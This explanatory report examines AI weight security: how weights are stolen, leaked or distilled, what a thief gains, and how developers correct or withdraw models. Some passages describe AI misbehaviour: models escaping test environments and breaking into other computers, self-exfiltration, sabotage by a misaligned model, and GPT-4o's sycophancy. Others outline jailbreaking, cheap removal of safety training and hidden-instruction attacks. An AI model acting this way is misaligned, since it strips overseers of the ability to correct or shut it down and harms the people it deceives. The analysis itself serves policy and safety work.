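# Securing AI model weights: preventing misuse, keeping the developer's control, and the cost to outside scrutiny

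## What are model weights, and why does controlling a model depend on who holds them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. The weights and a small amount of code make up the trained model, so anyone with a copy can run, alter and share it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to these "closed-weight" models over the internet. Other developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download.

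Weight security is the effort to prevent people from copying a model's weights without the developer's permission. Companies have always had a commercial reason for it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the public has a stake too, because frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) may become important to national security. Weight security also matters for safety, because a developer cannot correct or shut down a copy it does not hold. However, protections against theft also stop outsiders who want to check whether the model is safe.

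### How training makes the weights and inference uses them

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. An incoming 2 contributes 1 to the sum if the weight is 0.5, and −6 if the weight is −3.

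Training starts from weights that are close to random. The model guesses the next fragment of a text, a program measures how wrong the guess was, and the program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. Each weight moves a little in the direction that helps:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

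The process runs through billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No engineer chooses any of the weights. A second stage, post-training, further adjusts the same weights, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. During this stage the model learns to behave like an assistant and to refuse certain requests.

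Inference means running the finished model. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through the model's layers, and gets back a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights do not change during this process. None of these steps requires the developer, because the weights are a file of plain data and the arithmetic works as well in someone else's data centre as in the one where the model was trained.

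### A trillion numbers on a portable drive

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. A copy would cost only the price of the drive, while Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

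Real files are close to this size. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and takes up 958.52 gigabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*. File size depends as much on the number of bytes per weight as on the number of weights. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba occupies 56.9 gibibytes at two bytes per weight and 29.0 at one (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits, or half a byte, each. Multiplying gives 1.4 terabytes, and the download is 1.56, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. So the parameter count nearly tripled in a year, while the file grew by about 60%.

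RAND considered the size of model weights an advantage for the defender, because terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a short document, and it expected frontier models to grow a good deal. Size helps against theft over a closely watched network, where a terabyte is conspicuous, but not against someone standing next to the machine, who can easily copy the weights to a pocket drive. Judging by the Kimi files, a model's parameter count can also grow without its file size growing as much. Closed developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, so it is hard to know how far this applies to them.

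The main reason to guard the weights, rather than the training data or the design, is that they contain the results of all the expensive work. A thief who takes only the data or the training methods still has to pay for the computation. RAND also thought the weights were easier to protect than the rest. Much training data comes from public sources, and an engineer can memorize a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which many employees need to know. Many employees also use the weights, but few need to be able to read out the whole file.

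### What a holder needs besides the weights

According to RAND, abusing a stolen model also requires enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. In practice, the holder also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto chips and answers requests, and someone who can set it up.

Kimi K3 shows roughly how much hardware a large model needs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes free serving software that supported the model on the day of release, with the simplest setup using eight top-end chips from Nvidia or AMD. The model consists largely of 896 "expert" sub-networks. Only 16 of them work on any one token, but all of them have to be in memory, and the model barely fits in a single eight-chip Nvidia server. Running it on older chips takes more of them. One user reported on Moonshot AI's download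 page for the model that they had run it on 16 chips across two machines. The first serving program they tried ran out of memory because of a bug. The second worked after two configuration fixes and took 13 minutes to start. It then produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request, or roughly 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests, which is slow for a business but enough for a small group with a specific goal.

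A smaller budget may be enough to run a compressed copy of a large model. Willison relays a developer's report that Kimi K2, compressed to four bits per weight, ran at a usable speed on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

These are favorable cases, however, because Moonshot AI wanted people to run its models, and the vLLM team had previewed its work on Kimi K3 a week before the weights came out. Much of that work was code written specially for Kimi K3's unusual design. Someone who stole a closed model would have to write the equivalent code or steal it too. That may well stop an amateur, but it would only delay a state or a rival AI company.

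### Which safeguards travel with a copy

Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, and their location matters a great deal. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system that a company builds around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components to a model such as GPT-5. Such a system may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

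Suppose a customer of a closed service asks for help in making a pathogen more dangerous. A filter may block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the model may refuse because of how post-training changed its weights. If the model answers, a second filter may block the answer, and the company may notice the exchange in its records and ban the account. Only the refusal comes from the weights. The filters, records and ban depend on the developer's separate software and staff, so they don't apply to someone who runs a private copy of the model.

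A copy of the weights keeps the model's trained refusal but none of the developer's other safeguards, and the new holder can undo the refusal with further training. Bengio and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, whose safeguards are easier to remove and which people can run where nobody is monitoring them. The same reasoning applies when the developer did not choose to release the weights.

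### How a capability leaves its developer

The simplest route is deliberate release. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and Willison counted seven companies already selling access to it through a single marketplace. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the model very near the frontier at release, above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one benchmark and second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office-style work. In RAND's view, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Such a release also limits how much misuse any other company can prevent by guarding a model of similar ability.

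A leak happens when someone the developer trusted with a copy of the weights publishes it or passes it on without permission. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It relied on reports about Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, so that case is relevant to any proposal to let outside researchers hold the weights of a closed model.

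Theft, also called exfiltration, is copying the weights out of the developer's control without permission. The thief may be an outsider who breaks in or an insider who abuses legitimate access. Insider theft has happened in this industry. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a task force on protecting AI data centres, cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. The engineer took documents rather than weights, but an insider who stole weights would be abusing the same kind of trust. RAND grades defences by the attackers they stop, from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the most capable states).

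The model itself might copy its weights to a place its developer does not control, which is called self-exfiltration. This differs from the "escapes" in the news in the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that models from both companies got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. A model can act on distant machines over a network while its weights stay where they were, and the developer can still switch it off. After self-exfiltration, the developer can no longer switch the model off everywhere.

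In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model gains some of the other's abilities without anyone taking its weights. Companies routinely and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but it can also be used to copy a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service, but how much the three developers gained from them is harder to establish. Anthropic is also not a neutral judge of the episode, since it uses it to argue for export controls on chips.

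Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. But even perfect security for the weights does not stop a customer from training a student model on the teacher's answers, and Anthropic thinks the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

### Misuse, misalignment and the developer's control

A model can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is when people use a model to cause harm, such as by attacking a hospital's computers. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend, which can happen without a malicious user. To guard against both, a developer relies on developer control, the practical ability to monitor, patch, retrain, restrict or retire every running copy of a model.

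The word "every" makes that definition hard to meet. When a company holds the only copies, it can fix the model for all users at once by changing it on its own servers. It can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI (2026) did with a research prototype involved in the summer's break-ins, which it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from its own researchers. The Center for AI Safety observes that developers have very little control over how open weights are used. The same is true of stolen weights, and the thief's intentions hardly matter. If a company discovers six months after a theft that its model sabotages certain kinds of work, it can retrain its own copies, but the stolen copy will still have the flaw, even if the people running it are careful and mean no harm.

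The claim under examination is that preventing theft of the weights both keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them and preserves the developer's ability to correct a model that turns out to be misaligned. Thiergart made both points in the 2025 talk, warning that thieves can remove safety training and that the developer loses any say over who uses the model. Thiergart added that strong containment would delay a model that tried to copy itself out.

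Outside researchers who want to know whether a model is aligned would often like white-box access, meaning the ability to inspect and alter the weights and the activity inside the model, but a developer that guards its weights well will refuse them a copy. This matters because the power to correct a model is useful only if somebody notices what needs correcting, and the developer's own staff may miss problems or have reasons not to look hard for them.

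## What can someone do with stolen weights that a paying user cannot?

Customers of a closed model can already use most of its abilities, usually for a modest fee. Stealing the weights is worthwhile only for what the company holds back. The argument for securing weights to prevent misuse therefore depends on how much the company holds back, and on whether a thief could get it more easily some other way.

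### Running a model with nobody watching

A thief avoids the filters, records and account bans that apply to users of a closed model, and the copy doesn't receive the developer's later fixes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and a bounty programme among the company's protections. A jailbreak that works on a stolen copy keeps working, because the developer can't patch that copy and the thief has no reason to.

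A thief can also keep trying. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who gets five attempts before a ban has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. Three hundred attempts raise that to 95%. The person who ran Kimi K3 on 16 chips got about 147 tokens a second, or 12.7 million a day. If each attempt used 100,000 tokens (an assumed figure), three hundred attempts would take less than two and a half days on that slow setup.

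A model that lacks some piece of knowledge will probably lack it on every attempt, so real attempts are not independent. The user also has to recognise a success. It is easy to test whether a program breaks into a computer, but checking the design of a pathogen takes laboratory work. Unlimited attempts therefore help a hacker much more than they help someone making a biological weapon.

Someone with stolen weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on how little this takes. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Yang and colleagues removed refusals with roughly a hundred examples. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK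 AI Security Institute found in 2025 that even safeguards built to resist tampering could be removed with a few dozen examples in a few minutes. That paper argues against restricting open models, so exaggerating the problem would not obviously help its case. Llama 2 is small by current standards, and retraining a model with trillions of weights would cost more, but still very little compared with training it originally.

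Paying customers can also alter a model to a limited extent. Some companies sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, and Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove the protections from a closed model. Unlike a stolen copy, the altered model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect the examples, watch what the customer does next and delete the model.

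Retraining can also add abilities. For example, an intelligence agency could train a stolen model on its private collection of software flaws without showing the collection to anyone. Even without retraining the model, a thief could use the weights to search for prompts that defeat its refusals, then try them on the developer's live service.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show unusually clearly how a customer's access differs from a thief's, because the two products have the same weights. Fable 5 is for the general public. Anthropic placed classifiers around it, which are programs that check traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and frontier AI development. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app informs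 the user. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small number of vetted partners who defend important software could use it.

Anyone who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would have Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions than Anthropic's vetted partners have. Unlike those partners, the thief would not answer to Anthropic for what they did, and could train away the model's remaining refusals.

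Stolen weights give a thief very little beyond free use for ordinary writing and coding, but they offer more for hacking. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development (writing programs that take advantage of a software flaw), while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 ends up answering those requests. A hacker who steals the weights therefore gains roughly the difference between Mythos 5's and Fable 5's scores. A customer could instead try to get past the classifiers, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible.

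In biology the gap is harder to measure. In one exercise that Anthropic cites, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus with the model's help. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had only a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. No pair worked without the model, so the judges could only guess that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Although the sample was only six pairs, Anthropic treated the result as its strongest single sign that the model might stand in for scarce expertise in developing new biological weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of that threshold, but called the judgment much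 less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic ran many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had made by removing the safeguards against harmful requests. So an AI company may itself hold a copy of the weights that needs no retraining at all, and a thief who knew where to look would presumably prefer that one. (Even this version sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks.)

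Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. This admission deserves some weight because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic also says it has no reason to think states are prioritising such attempts, but that judgment is much easier to get wrong because states keep their plans secret.

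Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that stolen weights carry the risks of openly released weights, potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer that plans an open release can keep hazardous material out of the training data or test how the model behaves after tampering. Anthropic built Fable 5 on the assumption that the classifiers would always be there, but a thief could run the model without them.

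### Withheld results and the model that found them

Companies also hold back discoveries that their models help to make. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies have not disclosed the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates. They told the US government before making the announcement, and officials issued notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), in its own notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while three agencies, including the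 NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Keeping such a result secret protects less than it seems to if somebody can steal the model that found it, because the thief can ask the model the same question.

How much less depends on what the models contributed. The statement credits researchers who were testing models, and the unpublished methods may include months of expert guidance and a lot of computing, which a thief would have to repeat. But the thief would have good hints from the announcement, knowing that the flaws exist, are mathematical, and do not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The thief would also know that two teams found such flaws separately, which suggests that finding them does not require rare luck. Repeated attempts also work well in cryptography, because a computer can often check a proposed attack by trying it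 on a small example.

A spy who wanted only these results would probably try to steal the mathematical paper, though. It is a much smaller file than a terabyte of weights, and reading it doesn't take a data centre. The weights could also be used to make further discoveries.

Rivals may also develop the attack through their own research, without stealing anything. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, mentions both routes, and the companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding similar things. Keeping the results secret and securing the weights can therefore only delay a hostile actor from obtaining the attack.

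The delay is worth having because both companies plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, after which an attack on the old cryptography would do them much less damage. The delay helps less with messages that people have already sent. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, and upgrading later cannot protect the messages they have recorded.

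Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept the argument. When they restricted access to the findings, they also tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Who would steal a model, and what for

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. They describe possible thieves ranging from amateurs to states. These thieves would have different goals, and some would struggle to run the stolen model.

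A state has the data centres to run a frontier model at full scale, and good reasons to keep quiet about having it. It could use the model to break into foreign networks or to look for ways to decrypt traffic it has recorded. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a thief could use the model to automate AI research, which may well be the use that appeals most to a state. A state already employs weapons experts, so in that work the model would mainly save them time. States are the thieves most likely to succeed and the best able to exploit what they steal. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that the industry leaders, officials and other experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's most important priority. The paper discloses that some of its authors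 work for a company that sells AI security services, but deterrence is a job for governments and would not obviously bring the company any business.

Criminal groups want money, and free open-weight models are good enough for most fraud. The reason to steal a frontier model would be its ability to find flaws in widely used software before the makers fix them. A group with that aim could run the model on a modest number of rented chips, since it needs a few good exploits and has no customers to serve. It might also sell the weights without running the model, or demand a ransom for not publishing them.

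Terrorist groups may be the most willing to cause mass death, but they are among the least likely to break into an AI company. A group could more realistically download the weights after someone else stole and published them. To run a model the size of Kimi K3, it would then need a server with eight top-end chips or a hosting company that doesn't vet its customers. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, so a leak would be dangerous even if the original thief had no interest in weapons. The help appeared limited in an Anthropic trial where five three-person teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported the least benefit in acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had critical gaps. But each team included a biologist with a doctorate, so the trial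 is weak evidence of how an untrained group would fare.

A competitor with its own chips and engineers would want stolen weights to save on training costs. Selling the stolen model openly would invite a lawsuit, so the competitor would more likely study its design or privately use its outputs to train a model of its own. Weights are far more useful for this training than a paid account. A customer sees only the tokens the system picked, while someone running the weights can also see the probability of every alternative and any reasoning the service hides, and can generate as much output as their chips allow.

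### If open-weight models are only months behind

One objection is that a theft adds danger only for some months, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about that long. A would-be thief could wait and then, like anyone else, download an equally good model.

Recent releases support the objection. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. Kimi K3's weights came out 48 days after the date on Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the only model that beat K3 on the test of office-style work. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights on launch day to automate office work would have gained little for the risk, because they could soon have downloaded K3 instead.

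However, a high score on office work is poor evidence of how Kimi K3 compares with Mythos 5 at writing exploits or designing pathogens, the abilities that Anthropic's classifiers keep from customers. An open model at the level of Opus 4.8 gives a hacker about as much help as Fable 5's customers already get.

The interval is also longer than release dates suggest. A closed model exists inside the company before the public can use it, so the lead a thief could gain is

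lead = time between internal use and release + time between release and an open equivalent

If a company tests a model for three months before release and an open equivalent appears four months after release, a thief who takes the weights when testing starts is seven months ahead of anyone who waits for the open equivalent. The cryptographic discoveries came from unreleased models, for which the period between release and an open equivalent has not yet begun. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that a model only employees use may be no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

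A few months can matter a great deal if defenders use them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the defenders of important software before offering its full hacking ability to anyone else. This only makes sense if attackers lack an equivalent in the meantime. The two companies' move to new cryptography will take about seven months from the announcement. If a thief gets the model in the first month, the defenders lose most of the head start the plan depends on.

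The objection holds for abilities that open models already have, so the argument from misuse has to be made again for each new generation of models. The objection also relies on open models continuing to arrive at this pace, which depends partly on distillation.

### Whether distillation makes theft unnecessary

A second objection is that nobody needs to steal weights when they can pay for a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the advisory alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The allegations against each company below come from The Next Web's *US intelligence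 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | What the advisory alleges |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, to make training data for R1 and other models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of queries to 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
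| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of written-out reasoning and of data for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and attempts to slip hidden instructions into Anthropic's coding tool |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

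The companies allegedly spread their requests over fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details, and their systems switched automatically to another route when one closed. The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

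According to the advisory, distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI, and DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it acquired this way. That may be true of the data, but the timing of Kimi K3 is a reason for caution about calling distillation the core. Kimi K3's weights came out just under seven weeks after Fable 5 became available, and the main stage of training a large model takes weeks or months, so Fable 5's answers can hardly have shaped more than the end of the process. Moonshot AI still had to pay to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, an expense that someone who stole the weights would have avoided.

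Distillation passes on what a model shows in its answers, such as how it works through a coding problem or uses software tools, but it works badly for anything the developer keeps out of them. A distiller who asks Fable 5 for exploits gets a refusal or Opus 4.8's attempt, so the student model learns at best from the weaker Opus 4.8 in the very areas where Mythos 5 is most dangerous. Nobody outside the company can distill an unreleased model, because it has no customers. Even the accusers don't describe the copies as complete. In an April memo quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, wrote that distilled products can appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks".

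Paying users can recover some of a model's hidden reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem. Developers often conceal this text because it makes excellent training material. The advisory describes prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has just given, which recovers at least an imitation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) says that in October the security firm Xint reported a flaw in an OpenAI process that let its researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Leaks like these give customers some of what a thief would have, though developers can close them once they know about them.

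Kratsios's memo warns that distillers can also deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models. This makes distillation a misuse risk in its own right, especially when anyone can download the student model's weights.

Developers can defend against distillation with measures unrelated to securing the weights. Fable 5 has a classifier for distillation attempts, and the agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that any customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know it.

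Distillation is a good substitute for theft when a rival company wants a competitive general-purpose product. A state that wants the best available hacking tool, or a model nobody has released, still has a reason to steal. Most criminal and terrorist groups cannot distil a frontier model, because they have no large model of their own to train, so they have to rely on stolen or distilled models that others publish.

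## What can a developer still do to a model if no copy has escaped?

A developer that holds every copy of a model can keep changing it after release. It can add a filter, patch a flaw, go back to an earlier version, retrain the weights, choose who gets access, or withdraw the model. Companies have done all of these things since 2025, though mostly for problems much milder than a model that works against its makers. Their experience gives a fair idea of how fast each measure works and how much depends on somebody noticing the problem.

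### Correcting a model that people already use

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a company correcting a model already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

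The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it patched the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem without changing any weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which it could do only because it had kept the old weights. It took about 24 hours to do this, to avoid causing new faults. Users got a partial fix about three days after the rollout began and a full one after about five.

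The sycophancy was a mild case of misalignment, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. The company could fix it because it controlled the copies behind ChatGPT. But retraining had caused the problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training. The April version added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Retraining goes deeper than a patch because it changes the weights themselves, but it can introduce flaws as well as remove them.

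OpenAI also had some warning before launch, when some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. Users noticed the flaw within days, because flattery is easy to spot. A model that wrote subtly insecure code for a few customers might go undetected for a year, and the developer would be able to correct it all that time but wouldn't know it needed to.

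A developer can add a filter without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way in June 2026 to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

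To find such techniques, a developer needs records of what people ask. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this policy as having real costs for the company.

### Restricting access and withdrawing a model

Besides a new filter, the Amazon finding led to a US export order with much larger consequences. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to either model without an export licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

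According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's account of the dispute, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement for listed organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted all remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

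Few events show a developer's control over its model as clearly as Anthropic's withdrawal of a product that, by its own count, hundreds of millions of people used. The company made it unavailable everywhere in an evening. It could do so because users had only ever had a connection to the model, not a copy of it.

The episode also shows that a developer can restrict access only by what it can check about its users. Anthropic could admit a list of named organisations, but it couldn't tell Americans from foreigners among its ordinary customers, so an order aimed at some users affected all of them. The withdrawal also hurt defenders. Axios notes that it weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world, who were among the people Mythos 5 was supposed to help.

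The withdrawal also probably did little to prevent misuse. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, several weaker ones could identify them too, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. The order did not restrict Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger, but Spencer Fane adds that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

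### What Meta could do after LLaMA leaked

Meta had far fewer options after it lost control of LLaMA in 2023. It released the model to approved researchers that February under a noncommercial licence. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, where users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. A member of the message board 4chan posted the link, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

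Meta did not deny the leak, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It then turned to copyright law, sending its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 20 March. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 linked projects, which probably made the weights a little harder for a casual user to find. But a takedown notice works only on a website whose operator will act on it. Meta could not access the computers of people who had already downloaded the file, see what they were doing with it, or send them a better version.

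In a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas a released model will always be available to bad actors. They complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message in which a fraudster posed as someone's son and asked for money. OpenAI could tighten ChatGPT's refusals at any time, but if Meta trained a successor to LLaMA that refused such requests, people could still use the original.

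The letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. It gave false and troubling answers, and Stanford took it down shortly after release. Stanford could do this because it hosted the chatbot itself, but the LLaMA weights stayed in circulation.

The LLaMA leak provides little evidence of harm. The senators cited people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, but otherwise wrote mostly about what might follow. LLaMA was weak by present standards, and Meta later published the weights of its successors. The case does show that a large company with good lawyers could not get its model back, even though it acted within weeks.

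### Thirty harmful uses or three hundred

A flaw can cause more harm through an escaped copy than through a hosted service, even if few people use the copy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flaw causes 10 harmful uses a day on a hosted service and the developer fixes it in 3 days, for a total of 10 × 3 = 30 harmful uses. If somebody stole a copy before the fix and people use it a tenth as much as the service, the flaw causes 1 harmful use a day in the copy. If the copy stays useful for 300 days, the total is 1 × 300 = 300 harmful uses.

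The ratio between the two totals is

stolen ÷ hosted = (use of the copy ÷ use of the service) × (days the copy stays useful ÷ days to the fix)

or 0.1 × 100 = 10. The copy does ten times the harm with a tenth of the use, because nobody fixes it. But the result is only as good as the numbers that go in, and fairly modest changes wipe out the difference:

| What changes | Harmful uses, hosted service | Harmful uses, stolen copy |
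|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 300 |
| The developer takes 30 days to find and fix the flaw | 300 | 300 |
| The copy gets 1% as much use as the service | 30 | 30 |
| A better model replaces the copy after 30 days | 30 | 30 |

Three days is a reasonable guess for a conspicuous flaw, judging by GPT-4o, but far too short for a subtle one. The assumption that stolen copies would get a tenth of the use is shakier. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that would mean tens of millions of people running stolen weights. That might happen after a public leak, but a state that kept its copy secret would have far fewer users.

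However, the people using the copy in this example are ordinary customers who run into the flaw by accident, whereas criminals would look for it. If criminals triggered the flaw 100 times as often per use, the copy would still lead to 300 harmful uses with a thousandth of the service's traffic.

The example also assumes that the thief leaves the flaw alone. That is a safe assumption for a jailbreak, but a thief who noticed that a misaligned model was sabotaging their work would want to retrain it. They might never notice, and the developer's findings would help them only if published. How long a misaligned copy stays dangerous therefore depends a good deal on the thief's skill.

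### Copies that other organisations hold with permission

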